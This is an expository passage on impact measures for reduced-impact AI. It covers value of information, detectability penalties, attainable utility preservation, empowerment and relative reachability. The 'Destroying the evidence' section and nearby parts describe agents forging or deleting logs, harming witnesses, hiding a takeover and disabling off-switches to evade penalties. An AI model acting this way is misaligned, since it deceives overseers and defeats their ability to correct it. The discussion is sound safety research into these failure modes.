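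Background facts can make even an agent that does nothing seem to matter. Suppose a warning light comes on if the agent is running or if there is a fire at the main substation. Fires are rare, but they always cause a blackout. If S includes the fact that the light is on, learning that the agent is off means that there must be a fire. Learning that the agent is on explains the light, so a fire remains unlikely. The chance of a blackout differs by about 0.99 between the two cases. Limiting S to what the observer knows would avoid the voter problem, and would avoid this one unless the observer has seen the light.

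### What the news is worth to someone who can act on it

The decision theorist Ronald Howard developed a different measure in the 1960s. His value of information counts news only if it could change a decision:

value of information = E[ max over a of E(u | a, news) ] − max over a of E(u | a)

The first term is what someone can expect to get if they choose the best action a after hearing the news, averaged over what the news might be. The second is what they can expect to get if they choose without hearing it.

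Suppose that a hospital would lose £1 million in a blackout and can hire a generator that prevents the loss. The tampering agent has a 50% chance of being on, so the overall blackout risk is 1.5% and the expected loss is £15,000. If the generator costs £12,000, the hospital will hire it. If the hospital learned that the agent was off, its expected loss without the generator would be only £10,000, so it would save £2,000 by not hiring. The agent is off half the time, so the news is worth £1,000 on average.

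| Agent | Rise in expected loss without a generator | Value of the news, generator at £12,000 | Value of the news, generator at £25,000 | Value of the news, no generator available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only lights a lamp | £0 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Raises blackout risk from 1% to 2% | £10,000 | £1,000 | £0 | £0 |
| Certain to cause a blackout | £990,000 | £1,000 | £7,500 | £0 |

At £12,000, the news is worth the same for both harmful agents, because the hospital would hire the generator unless it knew that the agent was off. If no generator is available, the news is worthless however much harm the agent does. An agent that was going to kill everyone, and that nobody could stop, would score zero. The value also depends on how likely the agent is to come on. If the tampering agent comes on 99.9% of the time, the value falls from £1,000 to £2.

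Howard's measure gives something different, the value of looking at the lamp or the blackout record. If the lamp belongs to the tampering agent, looking at it reveals X and is worth the full £1,000. A year's blackout record is worth nothing to a hospital planning for the following year. The hospital would hire the generator at £12,000 either way, because its expected loss without it would be about £16,700 after a blackout and £15,000 after a quiet year. So value of information is useful for deciding what to monitor, but the change in expected utility is a better guide to harm.

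### Finding an agent by its importance

Armstrong reversed the idea in *Detecting agents and subagents* (2015). If a powerful agent is the most important fact about the world, then looking for the most important fact might reveal the agent. He wanted such a method because agents need not have recognisable parts. Someone could hide one in the workings of the internet, or even in the movements of the solar system.

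Armstrong's definition starts with a slice of space-time around the moment when a superintelligent agent comes on. The agent is the part of the slice that it would be most valuable to know about or to change. To make this more precise, he imagines a second, hypothetical agent that only wants resources. This second agent sees everything in the slice but cannot act, and it can pass only a limited amount of information to a copy of itself that can act. It would almost certainly tell the copy about the first agent, since almost any other agent would compete with it for resources. In another version, the hypothetical agent can flip a few bits of the world, and we see which ones it chooses.

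These versions can give different answers. The message version measures the value of information, so there may be no point in mentioning an agent that the copy can do nothing about. But if the hypothetical agent can flip bits, the switch that turns on an unstoppable rival is an obvious one to flip.

Armstrong also suggested tracking importance over time. If it suddenly jumps from one place to another, the agent may have built a subagent, another agent that works for it. If changing the first agent's goals would still be very valuable, the first agent probably still controls the subagent.

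An agent could try to defeat the method with a hash function, which turns any data into a short code that changes unpredictably when any part of the data changes. It could hash the positions of all the atoms in the solar system and base its behaviour on the result. Every atom would then be important, and the agent would no longer stand out. Armstrong replies that the atoms' positions matter only because the agent is there. This reply uses relative importance, because it compares how important everything else is with and without the agent.

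One commenter objected that the definition picks out powerful things rather than agents. Armstrong had accepted in the post that it might identify something other than an agent, but said that anything it found would have to be very important. An asteroid on course for Earth would qualify, for example. This is acceptable if the definition is used as an alarm, but importance alone cannot show that something has goals.

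### From news to ability

Alexander Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018) also considers a large set of goals, but it measures how well the agent could achieve each goal if it tried, whereas Armstrong and Levinstein's formula measures how well each goal can be expected to turn out. Making one paperclip leaves the agent able to do almost anything else, but turning the planet into paperclips uses up resources that other goals would need. Turner called his method attainable utility preservation, or AUP.

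Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave a version that they could test. The designer supplies some extra goals, called auxiliary rewards, alongside the agent's real task. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward that the agent could expect if it took action a in situation s and then pursued goal i as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing, written ∅:

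penalty(s, a) = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

The agent then maximises

task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

where λ is the weight of the penalty, like μ in the earlier formula, and scale(s) can be the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅). Dividing by this sum means that the penalty stays the same if someone multiplies all the auxiliary rewards by the same number. It does not solve the whole scaling problem, because multiplying just one of them by 1,000 would still let that goal dominate the sum.

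The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off-switch and then sits still may have no visible effect on the world, but it has become better able to pursue almost any goal. The penalty for this may be small, though, unless we look far enough ahead. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an auxiliary goal gives one point for every step that the agent stays on, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. With the discount rate from their experiments, disabling the switch immediately gives Q = 250 and waiting gives 249, since the agent could still disable it on the next step, so the penalty is only 1. We could instead compare two plans, one in which the agent disables the switch and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing throughout. The agent stays on under the first plan and shuts down under the second, so the penalty is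 much larger.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five grid worlds. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person. An AUP agent that planned nine steps ahead passed all five tests using randomly generated auxiliary rewards. An ordinary learner failed the first three. Relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises an agent for making states harder to reach, failed the off-switch and vase tests. However, the worlds were tiny, and the planning agents had perfect models of them. Turner and colleagues also expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and counted gains as well as losses, so the results do not show that measuring abilities is better than measuring reachable states.

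In the crate test, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect. The experimenters would have expected to need a huge number if the abilities to achieve different goals were unrelated. They took the small number as evidence that protecting the ability to pursue arbitrary goals tends to protect the ability to pursue the right one.

A harder test was SafeLife, a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die according to simple rules. Its creators, Wainwright and Eckersley, said in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) that AUP needed more research before anyone could apply it to large, changing environments. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then tried AUP on four SafeLife tasks in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), using a single auxiliary reward that a neural network had learned from random exploration. They measured side effects by how much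 the agent disturbed green cells unrelated to its task.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without the penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build grey cells, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build grey cells, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |

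A simpler penalty for changing any cell from its starting state prevented more side effects than AUP in the second and fourth tasks, though the agent earned less reward. Nothing changed in those worlds unless the agent disturbed it, so the starting state was a good guide to what to preserve. In the third task, the agent with this simple penalty usually earned no reward at all. The AUP agent stopped moving entirely when λ was high. Turner and colleagues also evaluated the agents on their training levels.

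These experiments show that penalising changes in ability can reduce side effects in a game with billions of possible states, though the size of the reduction varies greatly between tasks. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of the penalty but replace the Q-values with overseers' scores, partly because the original requires optimal Q-values and has no principled way to choose λ.

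An AUP penalty would be small for the lamp if few goals depended on it. The blackout is harder to score, because the formula uses the agent's abilities, which Turner treats as a stand-in for what people can achieve. An agent with its own power supply could lose much less in a blackout than the hospital would.

### Can a measure be neutral about values?

Turner wanted AUP to be "value-agnostic", meaning it would measure impact without needing complicated information about what people want. This would be useful because impact measures are partly insurance against failing to teach an AI human values. A measure that depended on learning those values could fail for the same reason.

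Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, argued that no such measure could work. In his example, a robot has to cross a shallow pool, and its fastest route would knock a bucket of water into the pool. The bucket's water has a slightly different balance of salts. If people only want a bucketful of water, the robot can easily refill it. If they need the precise salt balance for an industrial purpose, the damage is difficult to undo. If the water comes from the last bath that someone's husband took before he died, the robot can't replace it. The robot's movements are the same in all three cases, and only the owner's preferences determine how serious the damage is.

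Turner replied in the comments that an AUP agent would walk around the bucket, because kicking it over would affect the agent's ability to achieve most goals. He also thought the example missed the point of AUP, which was to stop an agent from taking away people's power to get what they want. Armstrong answered that avoiding the bucket cannot be a general policy, because almost everything an agent does is irreversible according to some utility function, and an agent that avoided all such actions would do nothing. Turner's reply may be enough if the only aim is to prevent catastrophe, but Armstrong's point is that the agent must also be useful, and so must sometimes kick the bucket.

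Other commenters tried to separate the cases without asking what people value. Michael Cohen suggested looking at the cost of replacing the water. If the salt mixture is expensive to recreate, losing it sets back every goal it would be useful for, so AUP should give a larger penalty. Donald Hobson proposed looking at later consequences. If the wrong salt balance would make a nuclear reactor explode, a rule against predictably affecting large amounts of energy would protect the bucket. Both ideas could handle the industrial water, but neither protects the bathwater, because it has no further use and spilling it releases hardly any energy.

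Victoria Krakovna, who developed relative reachability with colleagues, accepted Armstrong's central point but did not think it was fatal. Designers can give the penalty less weight when the task is urgent, such as putting out a fire across the pool. They can also give more weight to the states or goals that people care about, and the AI might infer some of these from how people have already arranged their surroundings. She thought an impact measure was worthwhile if it needed less information about human preferences than learning human values in general. Armstrong agreed, and thought such a measure needed some human preferences but not all of them, because people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact.

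The bucket argument therefore shows that a measure cannot be completely neutral and still leave the agent useful. The utility-set formula supports the same conclusion, because it returns to counting changes in probability when every utility function is included on an equal scale. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna said that a useful value-agnostic measure was probably impossible, and credited Rohin Shah with the point. She was unsure whether adding preferences to an impact measure would be any easier than learning human values in general, but thought a separate term for low impact might make the AI's reward function easier to interpret.

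## How much evidence would a later observer need to tell that the agent had been there?

Another way to measure an agent's impact is by how easily someone could tell, long afterwards, that it had ever been on. Armstrong and Levinstein introduce the idea with a person who may have lived in nineteenth-century London. If we cannot tell whether this person existed, even with a partial description of them and all the evidence available today, they probably had very little impact.

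The result of the test depends on how we describe the agent. Nobody can tell today whether there was a serial killer called Jack the Ripper who had exactly 100,000 hairs on his head at midnight on 1 January 1888. His murders had an impact, but the number of hairs on his head left no trace. Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this problem by asking only whether the agent's switch-on signal got through (X) or failed (not-X).

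The observer has to be hypothetical because, as *Reduced impact AI* points out, an agent might hide its effects from every human investigator or leave no humans alive to investigate. Armstrong therefore imagined an ideal reasoner with almost unlimited time and memory that examines a slice of the future, such as the position and velocity of every particle fifty years after the agent is activated. Any effect the agent has sixty years after activation must pass through that slice. The data must be slightly noisy, because perfect data in a deterministic universe would let the reasoner reconstruct the whole past. The real agent can't run the ideal reasoner, but it can estimate what the reasoner would conclude.

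### From the whole future to a random sample

Armstrong's 2013 penalty was the agent's estimate of the likelihood ratio, P(slice | X) / P(slice | not-X), that the ideal reasoner would calculate from the slice. Armstrong and Levinstein first tried the average difference between the two probabilities, but any complete description of the future is so improbable that this difference is close to zero for every agent. The ratio doesn't have this problem. For example, ten irrelevant coin flips divide both probabilities by 1,024, which leaves the ratio unchanged.

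A reasoner that sees the whole slice might detect any agent, however little it did. *Reduced impact in practice* (Armstrong, 2014) describes a computer in a shielded room that calculates digits of the number *e* and then has its program deleted. The computer still emits a little radiation, so some evidence of it should remain after fifty years. To address this, Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, had the reasoner sample the future at random. Almost any sample would reveal an AI that had filled the universe with paperclips, but evidence of the digit program would take far longer to find.

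They used the digit program as a standard. A paperclip-making AI would count as having reduced impact if the reasoner needed as much data to reach a 90-to-1 likelihood ratio for the AI as for the program. Armstrong noticed that the AI could cheat by finding out whether the program had run and writing the answer all over the universe, which would make both of them equally easy to detect. He suggested counting only evidence for the program that was not also evidence for the AI, but said this needed more thought.

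The 2015 formula drops the digit program and lowers the threshold to 10:

R = the smallest ρ for which E′[ P(g^ρ | X) / P(g^ρ | not-X) ] > 10, or E′[ P(g^ρ | not-X) / P(g^ρ | X) ] > 10

Here g^ρ is a random sample containing a proportion ρ of the data in the slice, and E′ is the agent's own estimate of the average.

### Checking the formula

R measures how much data the reasoner needs, so it is larger for agents that are harder to detect. Suppose the reasoner would need a billionth of the data to detect an agent that had conquered the planet, and half the data to detect one that sat still. Their values of R are 0.000000001 and 0.5. Under the objective U = u − μR, the conqueror receives almost no penalty, and the idle agent would score higher by covering the world in lamps. This is the opposite of what Armstrong and Levinstein intended. The earlier versions didn't have this fault, because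 the 2013 penalty was the ratio itself and the 2014 test was a comparison.

To fix this, we subtract a decreasing function of R. With 1/R, the conqueror's penalty is a billion and the idle agent's is 2. If the whole slice is not enough to take the ratio past 10, we can set the penalty to zero. Using 1 − R would also rank the agents correctly, but it could never exceed 1, and the penalty is supposed to have no upper limit.

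The formula also depends on which futures the agent averages over. Good, in *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, credits Turing with the theorem that the expected likelihood ratio for a false hypothesis is exactly 1. The proof takes one line, because each ratio's denominator cancels against the probability of seeing it:

Σ P(g | not-X) × P(g | X) / P(g | not-X) = Σ P(g | X) = 1

(The sum can be lower if some samples are possible only with the agent on.) Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, explain the result as a fair bet. Suppose a gambler bets £1 each year that the agent is on, and receives the likelihood ratio in pounds. On the power grid, where the agent raises the yearly blackout risk from 1% to 2%, a blackout pays £2 and a year without one pays about 99p. If the agent is off, the gambler gains £1 in one year out of a hundred, loses about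 a penny in each of the other ninety-nine, and so breaks even on average. This holds however harmful the agent would be if it were on.

In futures with the agent on, the expected ratio is

Σ P(g | X)² / P(g | not-X) = 1 + χ²

where χ², the chi-squared divergence, is the sum of [P(g | X) − P(g | not-X)]² / P(g | not-X). For one year of the grid, the expected ratio is 1.0101. So the first half of the formula can register an agent only if the average covers futures in which it is on. Armstrong and Levinstein average over the likely future given the agent's plans, and they want activation to be almost certain, so this condition probably holds. The second half of the formula has the ratio upside down, and its average in those same futures cannot exceed 1.

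Even when the average is taken over the right futures, a few samples with extreme ratios can dominate it. Suppose that the only trace of an agent is one record of a lit lamp, and that without the agent the record would have a one-in-a-billion chance of showing a lit lamp. A sample that includes the record has a ratio of a billion, and any other sample has a ratio of 1. The expected ratio passes 10 once ρ exceeds nine billionths, even though the reasoner has almost certainly not seen the record at that point.

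The expected logarithm of the ratio, called the expected weight of evidence, works better. In base 10, the record contributes 9 instead of a billion, so the average reaches the threshold of 1 when the sample covers a ninth of the data. The sign also makes sense, since Good's list includes Turing's result that expected weight is positive for a true hypothesis and negative for a false one, unless the experiment is irrelevant. But a lamp record that could never be wrong would give an infinite average for any sample. We could instead define R as the proportion that gives the reasoner an even chance of getting a ratio above 10, which for this lamp is one half.

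### How long detection takes

The weight of evidence also gives a simple estimate of how many observations an observer needs. I. J. Good, Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, describes him in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979) as one of the independent inventors of sequential analysis. In this method, an observer examines evidence as it arrives and stops when there is enough. Turing's idea was to add up the weights and accept a hypothesis when the total reached a threshold. He also saw that one could estimate the number of trials in advance. Abraham Wald later developed the theory much further without knowing of Turing's work.

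If the observations are independent and come from the same distribution, the estimate is

observations needed ≈ log(threshold) / KL divergence per observation

This works because the average weight per observation approaches the KL divergence as observations accumulate, as *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) proves. For the blackout record, dividing 3.32 bits by 0.0056 bits a year gives the wait of about 590 years mentioned earlier, while an observer needs to look at the lamp only once.

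Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove that log(threshold) / KL is a lower limit on the average wait. It holds for any rule for reading the blackout record that is sure to detect the agent eventually and has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever raising a false alarm. Wald's rule, which stops as soon as the likelihood ratio reaches the threshold, approaches this limit as the threshold rises. At a threshold of 10 it takes a little longer, because only a blackout can carry the ratio past 10 and each one adds a whole bit of evidence, which usually overshoots the threshold. Its average wait at this threshold is between 590 and 765 years.

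Wald's rule keeps false alarms within the one-in-ten limit. Chugg and colleagues explain this with a gambler who starts with £1 and reinvests everything each year. If the agent is off, the chance that the gambler ever reaches £10 is at most one in ten. An observer can therefore check the ratio every year, stop the first time it reaches the threshold, and still stay within the limit.

The wait varies a great deal from one history to another. Turing found that when the total weight follows a bell curve, its standard deviation in decibans is about three times the square root of its mean. At a mean of 10 decibans, which corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, the standard deviation is therefore about 9.5. Good called variation of this kind "disconcertingly large" in radar, and said the same was true of the wartime codebreaking. On the grid, after 590 years with the agent on, about one history in six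 would still favour the agent having been off.

The amount of evidence depends on the number of independent grid-years observed. If the agent tampered in the same way with 590 separate grids, observing them all for one year would provide as much evidence as observing one grid for 590 years. This supports Armstrong and Levinstein's expectation that an agent which optimises the world will leave traces everywhere. But fifty years of data from a single grid provide only 0.28 bits on average, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 1.2.

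These figures also assume that the observer knows what the agent would do. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* shows that if neither hypothesis is right, the evidence favours whichever has the smaller KL divergence from the truth. Suppose the observer is looking for an agent that raises the blackout risk to 2%, but the real agent raises it to 1.4%. The true risk is slightly closer to the off-forecast by that measure, so the longer the observer watches, the more confident they become that there was no agent. The ideal reasoner is supposed to avoid such mistakes, but the agent has to calculate the penalty with its own imperfect estimate of that reasoner.

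### Does undetectable mean unimportant?

An effect can be easy to detect but trivial. If reporters watch the agent being switched on, archives will still contain a record of it fifty years later, even if the agent did nothing else. Armstrong therefore put the agent in a private room, where its memory is overwritten after an hour and the room is then shaken vigorously. Random sampling also helps, because evidence of one lamp is hard to find among all the data in the world. But neither method accounts for how much a trace matters. A harmless chemical that the agent spread through the atmosphere would be easier to detect than a single murder.

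The inference from "undetectable" to "unimportant" is even weaker. The table applies the estimate to agents that raise the risk of a blackout from 1% by different amounts. The observer knows the risk in each case but sees only the blackout record.

| Yearly risk with the agent on | Average evidence per year (bits) | Years to reach 10 to 1 | Extra blackouts by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 0.00007 | 47,000 | 47 |
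| 2% | 0.0056 | 590 | 6 |
| 10% | 0.21 | 16 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 6.64 | 1 | 1 |

The subtler the agent, the more harm it can do before anyone detects it. For small increases, halving the extra risk roughly halves the yearly harm but quarters the yearly evidence, so the total harm before detection doubles. An agent could also spread the harm across 47,000 grids and cause 47 extra blackouts in a single year. The table applies only to harm that shows up nowhere but in the statistics. The ideal reasoner would be harder to fool, because it also sees the altered control software, the agent's messages and everything else in the slice.

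A single large event can also stay below the threshold. Suppose the agent knows how apricots affect the capricious voter and serves them to make Alice win the tied election. The likelihood ratio is only 2, because she had a 50% chance of winning anyway. Her laws and appointments may change the whole country, but they add no evidence about the agent beyond the fact that she won, so the ratio stays at 2. In general, an agent that leaves no other trace can bring about any one outcome that already had at least a 10% chance without the ratio exceeding 10. It could decide three tied elections (a ratio of 8) but not four (16). The gap between forecasts handles this case better, since it gives the agent a large penalty for deciding even one election on purpose.

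Some things matter to people but leave no usable trace. Armstrong gives the example of an agent that makes people's deaths more pleasant in undetectable ways, which would be good for those people but would not change the score. A reader commenting on *Reduced impact AI* pointed out that the agent could also simulate humans without restriction. If simulated people can suffer, the agent could cause a great deal of suffering and then erase the evidence, including its own memory. The same limitation applies to the forgotten Londoner, who could have left no record and still have been cruel to their children, if nobody recorded the children's lives either.

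### Destroying the evidence

An agent can lower this penalty either by doing little or by removing the evidence of what it did. Readers raised the second possibility in 2013. *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* describes an AI that builds a paperclip inside a box, which a bomb destroys after an hour. One commenter pointed out that people might still learn whether the AI had built the clip, and that a success might encourage more AI research. The AI would therefore try to build the clip without anyone finding out, perhaps by demolishing or subverting sensors, or by waiting until a few seconds before the explosion. The commenter considered this a fairly innocuous failure.

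Armstrong replied that his example assumed nobody was observing the AI and that people were very unlikely to detect the paperclip. He considered how to get useful work out of such a system to be the next problem. Those assumptions answer the objection for a sealed box that is about to explode, but the incentive returns as soon as someone installs a sensor. The penalty in that post was a difference between forecasts, but the objection applies even more directly to a penalty on detectability.

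Suppose a log truthfully records whether the agent came on, but 5% of logs go missing for other reasons. If the agent deletes the log, its absence has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.05, or 20, which is still suspicious. If 20% of logs go missing anyway, the ratio is only 5 and the agent is below the threshold. The agent can lower the ratio further by forging a log that reads "off". With a 5% loss rate, an "off" log has a 95% probability without the agent, so the ratio is 1/0.95, or about 1.05, assuming that the forgery is perfect and the agent is certain to carry it out. The people overseeing an AI need accurate logs, but this penalty gives the agent an especially strong reason to alter them. A person who remembers the agent is also evidence, so the agent could have a reason to harm witnesses, although doing so could leave more traces than it removed.

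Another commenter on *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* proposed a more alarming version, in which the AI makes its paperclip and then carefully takes over the universe so that nobody ever finds out. Armstrong answered that fooling people isn't enough, because the AI would know that its forecasts with and without the takeover differed. The commenter replied that the AI could accept this if the measured difference was small enough. A stronger penalty would make a cover-up less attractive, but it would also make the AI less willing to produce the paperclip.

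The ideal reasoner in *Reduced impact AI* makes a cover-up much harder, but a reader suggested that an agent could do whatever it liked for 49 years and then spend a year restoring the world to the state it would have been in without the agent. Armstrong replied that the agent would have to recreate the art and engineering of those 49 years, along with people who had false memories of them. It would also have to catch the light that had already left Earth, perhaps with mirrors around the solar system, and then hide the mirrors. He suggested giving the reasoner more precise data about regions far from Earth, where the escaping light would be. The reader had also proposed a second inspection at sixty years, and Armstrong extended this to cover the whole period between the two inspections.

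Armstrong's reply is persuasive for large changes, since doing nothing is much easier than rebuilding a civilisation. It is less persuasive for small ones, such as a deleted log that could easily have gone missing anyway. The reader also found a way to make a large cover-up easier. In the post's main example, the agent must aim a laser at a comet heading for Earth. Instead of destroying the comet, the agent could let it break up into a cloud of dust that hid Earth for 49 years, and would then have only Earth to restore. Armstrong called this "an interesting thought" and said he would have to consider it more.

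## How many bits of control do an agent's actions have over what follows?

An agent can leave no trace and still be able to do great harm. If it has gained control of the power grid but hasn't used that control yet, a later observer will find no blackout to explain. Empowerment can capture this case because it measures what the agent could bring about, whether or not it does.

### Counting the outcomes an agent can choose

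The definition comes from communications engineering. The capacity of a noisy wire is the greatest mutual information between the signals that go in and the signals that come out, when the sender may choose the inputs freely but can't change the wire. Empowerment treats the world as the wire, with the agent's action A going in and the later state S′ coming out. As a difference of entropies, the earlier formula is:

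empowerment = max over p(a) of [ H(S′) − H(S′|A) ]

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, reads this as a combination of variety and control. The first term is large if many outcomes are possible, and the second subtracts the uncertainty that remains once someone knows what the agent did. Suppose a button sends a hurricane to one of 1,000 stretches of coast at random. The agent can choose only between a storm and no storm, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. If it could also aim the storm, it could choose among 1,001 outcomes and would have nearly 10 bits.

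In a deterministic world, each action leads to exactly one state, so the second term is zero. Entropy is greatest when all outcomes are equally likely, so an agent that can reach N states has an empowerment of log N. For longer horizons, each sequence of actions counts as a single action. On an open grid, an agent that moves up, down, left or right can be on any of (n + 1)² squares after n moves. Three moves give 64 sequences but only 16 squares, or 4 bits. Ten moves give more than a million sequences but only 121 squares, or 6.9 bits.

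*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) measures empowerment for a simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid, where moves sometimes go astray. Over three steps, empowerment ranges from about 1.55 to 2.75 nats, equivalent to a free choice among roughly 5 to 16 outcomes. It is low in the corners and higher in the middle. It also rises near a waiting passenger and, once the passenger is aboard, near the destination, because the taxi can do something there that it can't do elsewhere. Nobody had specified that passengers mattered. This makes the measure attractive for safety, since designers can't list every position that matters.

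Jung and colleagues also explain why the definition takes a maximum. In their example, an agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to the same state and the last leads to a different one. If the agent chooses at random, it reaches the second state 1% of the time, so the mutual information is the entropy of a 1% event, about 0.056 nats (they give roughly 0.05). Empowerment is 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, because the agent can pick the last action half the time. If that action cuts off a country's electricity, empowerment measures the control of an agent that knows which key to press, rather than that of someone pressing keys blindly.

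The difference can grow with time. In another of their examples, an agent has two actions at each step and can enter a trap it cannot leave. After five steps, most of the 32 action sequences end in the trap, so mutual information with random choices has shrunk to the equivalent of 1.14 outcomes. Empowerment stays at two outcomes because the agent can still choose whether to end up in the trap.

When outcomes are noisy, finding the best mix of actions takes an algorithm. Jung and colleagues use Blahut–Arimoto, which starts with every action equally likely. For each action, it calculates the KL divergence of that action's outcomes from the outcomes of the whole mix. It multiplies the action's probability by the exponential of this divergence (in nats), rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1, and repeats. Actions with distinctive outcomes become more likely in each round. In the 100-action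 example, the last action's probability is multiplied by 100 before rescaling while the others barely change, so one round raises it to one half.

The work in each round grows with the square of the number of sequences, so sequences of ten moves on the open grid would need about a trillion comparisons. For deterministic worlds, Salge and colleagues try random sequences and count the different states they reach, which can only undercount them. A state that 1% of sequences reach has a 63% chance of turning up in 100 tries, but a state that one sequence in a million reaches has a 0.01% chance. Missing rare states may not matter much for an agent looking for room to move, but a penalty based on the same estimate would probably fail to account for a rare series of commands that shuts down the power grid.

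The number also depends on what counts as part of the later state, just as the gap between forecasts depended on the list of variables. Salge and colleagues note that an agent whose calculation includes only its location sensors will measure only its control over its location. The number also depends on what the agent knows. On an infinite grid, an agent that doesn't know its own position cannot predict where any move will take it, so its calculated empowerment falls from 2 bits to zero. A penalty based on the agent's own calculation would therefore be smaller for an agent that stayed ignorant.

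### Penalising empowerment

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests using empowerment as the penalty R. In its example, a cleaning robot carries a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics. The robot may never intend to use the water there, so a forecast of the room's future would be much the same with or without the bucket. Most people would still prefer the robot to leave the bucket outside, and a penalty on what the robot could do might make it do so. David Krueger raised the idea of penalising empowerment again in a 2017 note.

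The 2016 paper also explains why the idea "would not quite work" as written. Suppose an agent can press or not press a button that cuts power to a million homes. With only two actions, its empowerment is at most 1 bit, no more than a lamp switch would give it. Now suppose someone nearby writes down everything the agent does. Each action then produces a different record, so empowerment is as high as it can be, though nothing important has changed.

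Both problems arise because empowerment measures how precisely an agent can control its surroundings, and a precise effect can be small.

| What the agent can do | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|
| Raise the yearly blackout risk from 1% to 2%, or leave it alone | 0.0012 |
| Switch a lamp on or off | 1 |
| Cut power to a million homes with one button, or leave them alone | 1 |
| Type any ten letters, which a clerk copies down | 47 |
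| Switch each of a million homes on or off separately | 1,000,000 |

The agent with one button can do at least as much harm to the million homes as a whole as the agent with a million switches. Designers could deal with the clerk by leaving the notebook off the list of variables, as they would with the lamp. Coarse-graining can't help with the button, because an agent with only two actions has at most 1 bit of control, whichever variables are on the list.

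The third difficulty is that the penalty can encourage destruction. An agent standing next to a vase can leave it whole or break it, which gives it two possible outcomes and 1 bit of empowerment. Breaking the vase removes that bit, so an agent penalized for its empowerment at every step could do better by breaking the vase at once than by keeping the option to break it later. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* leaves better variants to future research, but describes it as somewhat encouraging that a formula this simple captures such a general notion of influence.

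An obvious fix is to penalise the agent for losing empowerment, to discourage it from breaking the vase. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) argues that this penalty can miss damage. In one of the paper's test environments, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. If the agent replaced the sushi with a vase, the vase would fall off the end and break. The agent could have lost some possible outcomes and gained just as many others, so its empowerment might be unchanged, and it would then receive no penalty for the broken vase. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna and colleagues, 2020) repeats the objection.

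They also reject the opposite approach of rewarding the agent for having as much empowerment as possible. This would discourage it from doing anything irreversible, but it would also give it a reason to stop people from doing irreversible things, such as eating the sushi.

Their own measure, relative reachability, keeps track of which states the agent can reach instead of just how many:

relative reachability penalty = average over all states s of max( R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0 )

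R(x; s) is 1 if the agent is certain to be able to reach s from x, and 0 if it has no way to. Designers can also make R smaller for states that take longer to reach. Suppose there are ten states, and the agent could reach states 1 to 8 in the baseline but can reach states 2 to 9 after its action. Its empowerment is 3 bits in both situations, so a penalty on lost empowerment would be zero. Relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.1, because the agent can no longer reach state 1, and gaining access to state 9 does not cancel that loss.

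Krakovna and colleagues did not test an empowerment penalty, so the swapped vase is an argument rather than an experimental result. They compared relative reachability with a cruder penalty that depends only on whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. An agent had to move a box out of its way, either into a corner, where it would be stuck, or to the side, where it could be moved again. In both cases the agent could not put everything back exactly as it was, so the cruder penalty was equally large, and the agent took the shorter route and pushed the box into the corner. With relative reachability it took the longer, safer route, because a box in a corner makes more states unreachable. Both penalties benefited from weights that the experimenters had tuned using a score for safe behaviour, which was hidden from the agent.

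Relative reachability still doesn't measure how much is at stake, because it averages over states and by default counts them all equally, whether the agent can no longer restore a cheap vase or somebody's eyesight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people care about and learning those weights from human feedback. Attainable utility preservation uses goals instead of states and needs a similar choice about which goals to include.

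Empowerment can also be a misleading measure of how much choice an agent will have later. Suppose one agent must choose between two rooms, and the door will lock behind it, while another can walk back and forth between two rooms forever. After any number of steps, each agent could be in either of two rooms, so each has 1 bit of empowerment at every horizon. If we recalculate after the first step, the first agent's empowerment has fallen to zero, while the second still has 1 bit. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019) uses a different measure called POWER, which is roughly an agent's average ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The paper proves conditions under which the best policies for most goals tend to keep an agent's options open, particularly when someone could shut it down. Turner and colleagues note that this doesn't prove that a superintelligent system would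 seek power.

### Causing an outcome or merely predicting it

Like the comparison of years with the agent on and off, mutual information can be misleading when weather affects both the agent and the power grid. Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani dealt with this by defining a causal information flow, which replaces P(S′ | a) with P(S′ | do(a)), as in the causal method described earlier.

In the earlier example, half of all years are stormy, and the blackout risk is 3% in a stormy year and 1% in a calm one. Suppose an agent raises a flag whenever it expects storms, and its forecasts are perfect. The flag shares about 0.0038 bits of mutual information with the blackout record, three times as much as the activation of the grid-tampering agent does. The flag's causal flow to blackouts is zero, because raising it in a calm year would not change the blackout risk.

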